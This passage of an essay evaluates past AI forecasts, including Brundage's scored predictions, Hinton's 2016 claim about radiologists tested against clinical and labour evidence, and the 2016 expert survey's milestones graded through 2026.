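| AlphaGo, as it played Fan Hui | 1,202 processors, 176 graphics chips | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 processors, 280 graphics chips | 3,168 |

The version that played Fan Hui was rated 232 points above him, so it should have won about 79% of its games and had a 31% chance of winning all five. On a single machine, it would have been about even with him. With one graphics chip, it would have been clearly better than Crazy Stone but much weaker than a professional. Brundage concluded that much of the apparent leap came from hardware and from a team of 15 to 20 people, when other Go programs had only one or two. He thought researchers would be less surprised by breakthroughs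 if they forecast progress separately for different amounts of money, data and computing power.

This is a good argument about 2015, but that much hardware was not essential for long. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself and ran on a single machine with four of Google's own AI chips. It beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

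Coulom and Bostrom correctly predicted that a program would beat top human Go players, but they expected it to take longer than it did, and neither named a new mechanism. By January 2015, a well-informed observer had good reason to expect such a win within about five years. Expecting it within 15 months would have required knowing how much Google was about to spend on the problem.

### A forecaster who kept score

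Before the match with Lee, Brundage gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and gave a 90% chance that one of the two players would win at least four games. He had projected AlphaGo's rating from the effect of adding graphics chips, and found that giving it minutes instead of seconds per move might be enough to reach Lee's level. Both forecasts were correct, but he didn't claim much credit because many others had also expected AlphaGo to win.

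In January 2017 Brundage published a list of forecasts with probabilities, and a year later he scored them. Eleven had come due, and seven of those were true. He had predicted, for example, that no human would beat AlphaGo in a five-game match (90%) and that the best median score on Atari games would be between 300% and 500% of a professional tester's (80%). The four failures were:

- a program that clearly beats people at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are hard to find (70%)
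- a really impressive result in transfer learning, the use of skills from one task in another (70%)
- better than human results on most tests of speech recognition (60%)
- a deep learning program among the top three in the yearly contest for the strategy game *StarCraft* (60%), where the best one came fourth.

Brundage graded himself with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast that comes true scores 0.04, and a 70% forecast that fails scores 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Brundage reported 0.22, which he called slightly better than chance. But he averaged twelve forecasts, including a follow-up about transfer learning that he had decided not to count. Without it, his score is 0.21.

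Brundage's average confidence was 70%, and 64% of his forecasts came true, so he was only a little overconfident. Eleven forecasts are too few to say much more about his calibration, but all four of his errors overestimated progress. He did best when he extended a trend in published scores and worst when he relied on an enthusiastic expert or on how fashionable a topic was. He also noted that the record Atari scores took far more computing power than earlier ones, so his correct forecasts reflected increased computing power as well as better methods.

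A twelfth forecast gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional *StarCraft* player by the end of 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar did this on 19 December 2018.

### Hinton and the coyote

Hinton made his forecast about radiologists at Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, a conference at the University of Toronto's business school. The university's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016) covered the event on 27 October. *Is the Singularity Near?*, an article on a website about MRI scanning, quotes him more fully than most reports do. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. He said that people "should stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added, "It might be ten years but we've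 got plenty of radiologists already."

People who quote the forecast often leave out the ten years. Hinton did so himself in June 2026, when he told Big Technology that he had expected radiologists to stop reading scans in about five years (*He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, 2026). This is also a stronger claim than his 2016 forecast, because a machine can be better at a task before people stop doing it.

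The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that neither Bengio nor Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected to the remark on stage. Gans found it compelling at the time, but he now separates Hinton's prediction that machines would read the images from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what networks could learn, but the advice also depended on what radiologists do, how many scans doctors would order, and what laws and insurers would allow.

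Specialist training in radiology takes five or six years in the United States, so if Hinton's shorter deadline had been right, a doctor who started in 2016 would have finished just as machines overtook radiologists.

A month later, Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital made the opposite forecast to an audience of radiologists. The Radiological Society of North America's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016) reports his view that AI would strengthen the profession rather than make it obsolete. Dreyer had more reason than Hinton to want this to be true, but he also knew the job better.

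### How well machines read scans

On some tests, deep learning overtook radiologists almost immediately. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 network that was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Its F1 score (explained in the section on language) was 0.435, compared with an average of 0.387 for four radiologists. But the test had only 420 images, and the radiologists had to work without the patient's history or a side view. The low scores also reflect how much the radiologists disagreed about what counted as pneumonia.

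Networks could do worse on X-rays from hospitals they weren't trained on. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health to train a network to detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from those two institutions but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

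One probable reason is that the network learned a shortcut, as Doersch and colleagues' network did when it used coloured fringes to locate patches. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could tell almost perfectly where an X-ray came from, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. Giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher score would therefore have improved predictions across the first two institutions but not in Indiana. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article, says accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a model moves to a different hospital.

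Even without such a drop, a good test result can mislead. Suppose a program detects 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. If half the people in a test have cancer, 90% of the program's alarms are correct. If the same program screens 10,000 people, of whom 50 have cancer, it finds 45 of them but also raises false alarms for 995 healthy people, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct.

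The best evidence comes from prospective studies, which follow patients as they come in, and some of the largest are in breast screening. In Sweden two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and the decision to call a woman back follows further discussion. In 2023 Karin Dembrower and colleagues reported a study in which a program also read the mammograms of 55,581 women.

| Readers | Cancers detected |
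|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the program | 261 |
| The program alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the program | 269 |

The program alone did about as well as two specialists, though radiologists still reviewed the cases it flagged.

MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, randomly assigned each woman to normal screening or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the program scored each mammogram for risk, and two radiologists read the riskiest ones while one radiologist read the rest. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. Some of the extra cancers may have been harmless, so the researchers waited two years to see how many cancers appeared between screenings. In January 2026 they reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could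 be due to chance, but the AI group is unlikely to have been worse off.

These programs each look for one disease in one kind of image, while a radiologist has to notice any abnormality. *Radiology's Last Exam*, a September 2025 test of 50 difficult cases, required a diagnosis without giving a list of answers. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Two months later Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%. General models were still well behind radiologists nine years after the forecast, but they were improving quickly, and 2026 models may have closed some of the gap.

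Hinton was partly right about the direction, since machines now match or beat radiologists at some narrow tasks. He was right about the mechanism, since these systems use deep learning and learn from far more images than a person could see. His five-year estimate was too short, and his ten-year estimate, which runs out this month, was long enough for breast screening but not for radiology in general.

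### From the test to the clinic

*Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reported in The New York Times that by May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 1,000 AI applications for medicine, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Hinton's figure of about a hundred in his 2026 interview is much too low. Most manufacturers only had to show that their product was similar enough to an existing one, which often doesn't require a trial with patients. According to Slashdot, 48% of radiologists use some form of AI.

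One obstacle is that each product is usually built for one task, such as detecting lung nodules on a chest scan. A radiologist would need dozens of these products to cover a normal day's work, and their false alarms would add up. If a hospital ran 20 independent programs on a healthy patient's scan and each was right 95% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

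Money and law are further obstacles. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. It is unclear who would be responsible if a program working alone missed a tumour. Gans writes that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because a faulty program could harm a great many patients, whereas a careless doctor harms one at a time. European regulators went a little further in 2022, when they allowed a Lithuanian company's program to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only when it finds nothing wrong.

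Hospitals therefore mostly use AI to help radiologists. The tools sort scans by urgency, sharpen images and summarise reports, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models. Lohr describes one that measures kidney volume, which predicts some kinds of kidney failure. A radiologist there used to measure it largely by hand, and the program saves her 15 to 30 minutes per examination. She accepts its measurements but still interprets them herself.

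### Jobs and pay

An economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% between Hinton's forecast and 2025, to more than 400. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in 2025. In May 2026, recruiters counted 7,469 open jobs, 1,470 of them vacant for over 60 days. The American College of Radiology expects the number of radiologists to grow by another 26% over 30 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

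Mousa's article puts their average pay at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, while a Medscape survey puts it at $571,000 for 2025, up 9% from the year before. That increase implies about $524,000 for 2024, so the two figures probably describe successive years. Consumer prices rose by more than a third between 2015 and 2025, so most of the 48% rise was inflation.

Radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images, according to Slashdot. If AI halved that time, 100 hours of work would take 82, and hospitals would need 18% fewer radiologists if nothing else changed. But if the number of scans and the other work that goes with them rose by 22%, hospitals would still need every radiologist. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Even if AI did all the interpreting, a 56% increase in the rest of the work would keep every radiologist employed.

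Hinton has now accepted most of this. He told Lohr by email in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. A year later, he told Big Technology that it had been "a bad prediction" because he hadn't realised that cheaper readings would lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans and had gone into radiology because he didn't like dealing with people. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on the hardest.

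The claim that he had meant only image analysis is hard to accept, because advice to stop training radiologists is advice about jobs. The forecast about jobs got the direction wrong, and the advice would have done harm if medical schools had followed it. A doctor writing in The New Republic in 2024 knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions, but the record number of training posts suggests that the effect on the shortage was small.

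Gans thinks radiology is encouraging evidence about other jobs, since it seemed more exposed to AI than most. Hinton answers that the effect on other jobs depends on demand. People want more scans when scans get cheaper, but he doubts they want more customer service calls, and he expects AI to replace call-centre workers.

### Practice games and patients

Go suited deep learning unusually well. The rules are exact, so a computer can play both sides and determine for certain who won. Losing a practice game does no harm, and the board is the same everywhere. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, while a person who played five games a day for 50 years would reach about 91,000. The 2016 survey had a separate question about when a program would win with only as much practice as a human player.

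A Go program can generate training data by playing against itself, but a radiology program needs real scans with reliable diagnoses. Confirming a diagnosis may require a biopsy or years of waiting, and for rare diseases there may be only a few hundred scans. Scanners, patients and record-keeping also differ between hospitals. A mistake can kill someone, so a hospital has to test a program before relying on it, and each test can take years. The MASAI trial, for example, began enrolling women in 2021 and reported its main result in 2026.

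The two forecasts also set different standards for success. AlphaGo had to win one match against one man, and could lose a game and still succeed. Software that replaces radiologists has to work every day on every patient, including the unusual cases. Go programs might not meet that standard either. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a freely available program stronger than any person, and found that KataGo often failed to respond when its opponent slowly encircled a large group of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the technique and beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games, without computer help during the games.

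## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked machine learning researchers for forecasts with dates. The team emailed 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied.

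Most of the researchers invited to take the survey didn't answer, and those who did might have been unusual. Compared with a sample of those who didn't reply, respondents had fewer citations and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years on average, against 11.1). But neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected human-level machines, so these differences probably had little effect on that forecast. Forecasts differed far more by where respondents had been undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

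### Thirty-two milestones

Grace and colleagues wrote 32 milestones, from winning at the video game *Angry Birds* to writing a best-selling novel, and asked each respondent about four chosen at random. At least 24 people considered each milestone. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

The survey asked some respondents how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked others for the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two forms are logically equivalent, but respondents answered them inconsistently. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers to both. For 15 milestones, the first group's median answer for a 50% chance was exactly ten years. The second group's median ten-year probability should then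 have been 50%, but it was lower for seven of these milestones and higher for three. Since some medians come from only a dozen or so people, part of the disagreement is probably random variation.

The form of the question also changed the overall forecast. The first group's medians put 28 of the 32 milestones within ten years, while the second group gave at least an even chance by then to only 16. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves from both groups. On this combined measure, 20 milestones had an even chance of being feasible within ten years, a period that ended in the middle of 2026.

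Grace and colleagues did not ask which methods would reach the milestones, so the forecasts can't be graded on that. They did ask how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade if conditions had been different. The median answer was 50% less if the cost of computing had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold, and also 50% less if algorithms had improved half as much. The typical respondent therefore thought that cheaper computing mattered about as much as better algorithms, which was a reasonable view given what happened next.

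### Every task or every job

Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They first asked a smaller group about four particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

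| Measure | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of years until an even chance | 40 | 90 |
| Median chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Combined forecast, years until a 10% chance | 9 | 20 |
| Combined forecast, years until an even chance | 45 (2061) | 122 (2138) |

These answers contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Yet the combined forecast had machines becoming able to do every occupation 77 years after they could do every task. For the next 20 years, the group asked about tasks gave a chance a thousand times that given by the group asked about occupations. Respondents also expected automating an AI researcher's job to take 50 years, ten years longer than automating every task.

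Perhaps thinking about surgeons and truck drivers made respondents notice difficulties that they overlooked when they thought about tasks in general. Or perhaps few had a settled opinion and most made up a number on the spot. In either case, quoting 2061 as the experts' forecast without 2138 hides how unsure they were. Answers also changed with a smaller difference in wording, between asking for years and asking for probabilities. The median respondent among those asked for years expected an even chance of HLMI in 40 years, while the median respondent among those asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance by then.

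### Scoring the first six and a half years

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked which of the 32 milestones had been met by February 2023. The survey counted a task as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year, so he compared the results after six and a half years with what respondents had expected to be feasible after five and a half. He used the group that had estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and rounded each forecast down to the last probability reached by then. For example, respondents gave a program that writes simple Python code a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten, so he treated this as a forecast of 10%.

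He then calculated the Brier score, the average squared error that Brundage had used for his own forecasts. Levermore judged that programs could write simple Python code by 2023, so that forecast scored (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. If programs had still been unable to, it would have scored only 0.01. Lower is better. His published grades give the following calculation:

| Forecast | Result by February 2023 | Milestones | Score for each | Total |
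|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Not met | 18 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 10% or less | Met | 6 | 0.81 | 4.86 |
| 50% | 3 met, 4 not met | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | Met | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All | 10 met, 22 not met | 32 | | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. Levermore had first reported 0.19, but commenters persuaded him to change two grades. He decided that no program had beaten the best *StarCraft* players after all, and that programs could now explain their moves in games. The *StarCraft* change didn't affect the result, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The other change raised a forecast's score from 0.01 to 0.81.

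The respondents therefore did a little better than someone who always answers 50%. They also got the overall pace about right. Levermore estimated that they expected about 9 milestones to be met by then, and he counted 10. Their score would have been 0.26 if every forecast had been 1.5 times as long, so that ten years became fifteen, and 0.29 if every forecast had been shorter by the same factor.

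Ten of the 32 milestones (31%) were met. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the respondents and a harder score to beat than that of someone who always answered 50%. The respondents were good at judging how many milestones would be met, but their score is little evidence that they could tell which ones. Shuffling their forecasts among the milestones at random gives an average score of about 0.27. Levermore reported 0.31, which seems to show more skill, but he shuffled them only once. The respondents probably had somewhat more skill than these figures suggest, because rounding their forecasts down made them look more pessimistic than they were.

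### Disagreements about the grades

Levermore called his grades a little subjective, and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones met. Each time a judge changes the grade of a milestone forecast at 10% from "not met" to "met", the score rises by 0.025, so five such changes would raise it to 0.34.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, written for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander graded the same list but counted 11 milestones because he included the history essay. Levermore had left it out after finding a teacher who gave two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or less. Levermore soon accepted that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot could write a good one, and calculated that counting it would raise the respondents' score to 0.24. The forecast was good, since the median respondent had given the milestone an even chance by 2023. The higher score was worse only because Levermore was measuring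 what people had expected a year earlier.

In the discussion under Levermore's post, people also disagreed about the following:

- **Translation:** Alexander thought ChatGPT translated as well as a fluent amateur. Levermore had asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they were better.
- **StarCraft:** DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019 but did not reliably beat the very best. One commenter argued that it would have if DeepMind had not limited its speed.
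- **Sorting and Python:** Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected that language models had seen the standard sorting programs in training. The milestones were about systems that receive only some examples of sorted lists.
- **Angry Birds:** Respondents had expected this to be one of the first milestones to fall, but no laboratory seems to have tried hard. A task can be feasible without anyone doing it, so the forecast may have been right even though nobody could show it.

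Alexander was impressed by the respondents' accuracy. By his count, they were too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six. Only *Angry Birds* fell outside the range between their 10% and 90% dates.

### The ten-year window

The two tables below grade the milestones on evidence up to October 2026. The grades are provisional because the survey's definition counts a task as feasible by June 2026 if a leading laboratory could have done it by June 2027. "Met" means that a public result fits the wording, "disputed" means that a result comes close or that the wording can be read two ways, and "not met" means that no known public result is close. The percentages are the median answers of the respondents who estimated the chance of success within ten years. The combined forecast also includes the other group of respondents, which is why it put all 20 milestones in the first table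 within ten years even though some of these percentages are below 50%.

| Milestone | Chance within ten years | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 50% | Judges rate the best systems close to professionals in several language pairs | Met |
| Translate speech in a new language, learning only from subtitled films | 30% | OpenAI's Whisper learned from transcribed audio on the web, but nobody has tested this exact task | Disputed |
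| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 65% | A 2023 version of Whisper matched or beat listeners in noise | Met |
| Read aloud like a voice actor, to an expert's ear | 50% | Cloned voices often fool ordinary listeners | Disputed |
| Handle phone banking as well as staff do | 40% | An Australian bank brought back jobs it had cut for a voice bot | Disputed |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 50% | Chatbots with web search | Met |
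| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 50% | Chatbots with web search | Met |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 40% | Chatbots since 2022 | Met |
| Write a high-grade history essay | 25% | GPT-4 got the top grade in an American history exam that includes essays | Met |
| Group pictures of unfamiliar kinds of object | 50% | Levermore and Alexander both counted this by 2023 | Met |
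| Recognise an object after seeing one labelled picture | 25% | Models can do this, but they may have seen the object in training | Disputed |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 50% | OpenAI's Codex in 2021, and many later models | Met |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 50% | Programs that learn to sort, though not in the way the wording implies | Disputed |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 | Met |
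| Beat the best *StarCraft 2* players from a video of the screen | 70% | AlphaStar came close, but did not work from video | Disputed |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | Agent57 passed the human benchmark on the usual 57 games, not on every game | Disputed |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 40% | EfficientZero needed two hours | Not met |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 90% | No known program has done it | Not met |
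| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 55% | Robots fold clothes, but slowly | Not met |
| Assemble any Lego set | 57.5% | Research robots build simple designs | Not met |

Nine of the 20 are met, seven are disputed and four are not met. The respondents had expected the other 12 milestones to take longer:

| Milestone | Chance within ten years | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
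| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 5% | DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored them in 2025 | Met |
| Prove publishable theorems routinely, and choose them | 5% | Models prove new results, but people usually choose the problems | Disputed |
| Film a scene from a new angle, given one short video | 50% | Alexander dates this to 2021 | Met |
| Explain a program's moves in a game to a layman | 30% | Levermore and Alexander both counted this by 2023 | Met |
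| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 30% | A robot beat the human half-marathon record in 2026 | Met |
| Write and record a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 27.5% | AI songs have reached smaller charts | Disputed |
| Imitate a particular artist's new song perfectly | 60% | Convincing imitations, some with human composers | Disputed |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 20% | Programs recover equations from data, usually with help | Disputed |
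| Play any computer game like a novice within ten minutes | 25% | GPT-6 Astra learns unfamiliar puzzle games | Disputed |
| Decode a new language from one bilingual document | 20% | Gemini 1.5 translated Kalamang, but had a grammar book | Not met |
| Beat the best Go players with as little practice | 10% | AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games | Not met |
| Write a best-selling novel | 1% | No known example | Not met |

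Of the 32 milestones, 13 have been met, 12 are disputed and seven have not been met. The ten-year probabilities add up to 12.9, so respondents who answered that question expected about 13 milestones to be met within ten years. They were right if none of the disputed milestones count as met, and much too cautious if most do.

However, their individual forecasts don't score well. On the 20 undisputed milestones across both tables, the Brier score is 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Including the disputed milestones gives a score between 0.24 and 0.37, depending on how the disputes are settled. Much of the error comes from two milestones. The respondents gave *Angry Birds* a 90% chance, but it did not happen, and they gave the Putnam competition a 5% chance, but it did. Without these two, the score on the undisputed milestones would be 0.25. These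 figures are not directly comparable with Levermore's 0.21, because he used the other group's answers.

### Writing and answering questions

The respondents were too cautious about most language tasks. They gave an average chance of 47% to the six milestones about translating popular languages, transcribing speech, writing essays and answering questions, and all six have been met. The exceptions are the two milestones about translating an unfamiliar language, neither of which has clearly been met. Respondents gave the five games in the first table a higher average chance, 64%, but only poker has clearly been met.

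In 2016, deep learning was making headlines in games. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Se-dol less than two months before Grace and colleagues sent their first questions. Laboratories later lost interest in games and moved their money to language models. The definition of "feasible" does not allow for this shift, but the evidence reflects it.

Some of the early grades for question answering were generous. Levermore and Alexander both counted the milestone for simple factual questions as met by ChatGPT, but the milestone describes a system that finds its answers on the internet. ChatGPT had no web access in 2022 and often made up answers. Chatbots that search the web fit the wording much better.

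The evidence on speech is better. In 2024 Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff compared human listeners with speech recognition systems in different kinds of noise. The newest version of Whisper did better than people in every condition except pub noise, where they did equally well. For reading aloud, Nadine Lavan and colleagues reported in 2025 that listeners judged cloned voices to be real 58% of the time, compared with 62% for real voices. That study used ordinary listeners and short clips, while the milestone requires fooling an expert.

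Creative work is harder to judge, because chart success depends on marketing and luck as well as quality. In November 2025 a song credited to Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped Billboard's chart for country downloads, which takes far fewer sales than reaching the Top 40. In a survey of 9,000 people that the streaming service Deezer published the same month, 97% could not tell AI songs from human ones. The survey suggests that a machine could write a hit, but it isn't evidence that one has done so.

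### Programming

Respondents forecast two programming milestones that look modest now. The harder one was to write a concise program for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, which students learn in their first year. Respondents gave it an even chance of being met within about eight years, which was slightly too cautious, since Codex appeared after five. Grace and colleagues did not ask about repairing a bug in a large program or building an application, which language models now do for software engineers every day.

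Stein-Perlman's objection still applies under a strict reading, because a model trained on thousands of quicksort programs can write one from memory. Levermore answered that "given" describes what the system receives when someone uses it, not what it saw in training. This reading is natural, because the respondents could hardly have expected a program to write Python without having seen any.

For the sorting milestone, Levermore relied on a program that learns roughly where each number belongs in the final order and puts it there. It sorted up to a billion numbers more than three times as fast as a standard method. But people designed most of the procedure, whereas the milestone describes a system that discovers how to sort without being told the form of the solution.

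### Mathematics

The respondents made their largest error in mathematics. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a yearly contest for university students in North America, within 34 years, by about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student scored 90.

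The problems had been public for almost a year, so the model might have seen solutions. But the Olympiad results of July 2025, described in the section on the *Nature* review, came from new problems, which makes it unlikely that memory explains everything. The respondents' error was a common one, since almost nobody in 2016 expected a system trained mainly on text to do well at proofs.

Survey respondents gave an even later date, about 2059, for machines doing research mathematics. In January 2026, Aristotle, a system that writes proofs a computer can check, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They did so with little human help. To reach the survey's milestone, a machine must routinely choose and prove theorems that are good enough for a top journal. Journals can take years to judge a proof, so it may be some time before anyone can say when machines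 passed this test.

### Physical tasks

Respondents thought it more likely than not that machines would be able to fold laundry and assemble Lego within ten years, and gave a running robot only a 30% chance. Only the running robot was achieved in that time.

In October 2024, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that emptied a dryer and folded the clothes, but more slowly than a person would. Clothes take a different shape every time, yet a shop employee can handle both a silk shirt and jeans without practice. Assembling Lego sets takes precise fingers and a good deal of force.

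Running has one simple goal, and engineers could build a robot's body specially for it. In April 2026 a robot made by Honor, a Chinese phone company, finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human record. At that average speed it would run 5 km in just under 12 minutes, while the human road record is 12 minutes and 49 seconds.

HLMI requires machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than people, so it has not arrived as long as a shop employee folds shirts faster than a machine. The combined forecast in 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, which is consistent with the fact that it did not.

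### How the date for HLMI moved

Later surveys repeated the question. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the results of AI Impacts' four surveys, including one it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey of 296 researchers in 2019.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance for every occupation |
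|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 2060 | |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2019 date is for machines that can do almost every task, which is a slightly easier standard. Some of the 2016 respondents also took the 2019 survey. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be strong evidence.

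The forecast date hardly changed for six years, despite the release of GPT-3 and AlphaFold. It moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. A change in the sample may explain part of this, because the 2023 and 2024 surveys drew on six conferences and journals instead of two. For the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented because those companies now publish less.

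The forecasts for tasks and occupations still contradict each other, but the gap between them shrank from 77 years in 2016 to 56 years in 2024. Respondents gave the latest answers in December 2024, only three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and those answers were already old when they were published.

### Does near-term accuracy say anything about HLMI?

People who did well on the milestones might also be right about HLMI. Levermore mentions some evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another, but found none on whether people who forecast well a few years ahead also forecast well several decades ahead. Even if they do, the survey measures the forecasts of a group, and different people answered in later years.

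The 2022 survey is a good reason for doubt. It repeated the 2016 milestones in the same words, including some that programs had already reached. Alexander found that nine milestones had happened earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, and none later. The respondents put the poker milestone in 2027, eight years after Pluribus beat professionals. ChatGPT reached five others within about three months, but the respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

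Alexander suggests that both results may arise because people turn a feeling for how hard a task sounds into a number of years, without working out a date. They put a task that sounds hard but not impossible about ten years away, whenever they are asked. This gave dates around 2026 in the 2016 survey, several of which were about right, but dates around 2032 in the 2022 survey for things that were months away. In the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's forecast date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if respondents had given the same number of years both times.

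If that is correct, the 2016 respondents did well partly because of when they answered. But the explanation doesn't fit the forecasts about mathematics. The 2022 respondents moved the Putnam milestone 24 years earlier, to 2027, and the research mathematics milestone 29 years earlier. Their Putnam forecast was off by only two years, so they had learned something from progress since 2016 in the subject where the 2016 respondents had been most wrong.

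The HLMI date in the AI Impacts surveys moved earlier all three times it changed, by 19 years in total. If forecasters make full use of the evidence they have, new evidence should move their dates later about as often as earlier. Three changes in the same direction could be chance, but they suggest that the 2016 respondents were too cautious about HLMI, however well they judged the pace of the milestones. This doesn't show that 2042 is right, because machines may take a long time to master the last few tasks, including physical ones.

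### Forecasters who compete

Perhaps AI researchers know about AI but not about forecasting. Metaculus is a website that lets anyone forecast thousands of questions and gives more weight to people who have been right before. Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI.

Grilo compared Metaculus's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which uses only how often something has happened before. If an event has happened in s of n years, the rule gives it a chance of (s + 1) / (n + 2) next year, so an event that happened in three of the last eight years gets 40%. Metaculus did better than the rule on AI by 0.88 points on the scale Grilo used, but its advantage across all subjects was 1.25 points. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or the Metaculus questions about it may be harder.

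This record can't be compared directly with the survey's, because most Metaculus questions cover a month or a year and forecasters can change their answers as news arrives, while the 2016 respondents answered once, in a survey that took about 12 minutes. Metaculus also asks about general AI in terms easier to check than HLMI. The harder version of its question requires a system that can answer expert questions, pass programming interviews, assemble a Lego set and convince judges in conversation that it is human. In July 2026 the site's forecast for this was October 2032. That is ten years earlier than the researchers' latest date for HLMI, but a machine could meet all of these requirements and still not qualify as HLMI, for example because it folded shirts more slowly than a shop employee.
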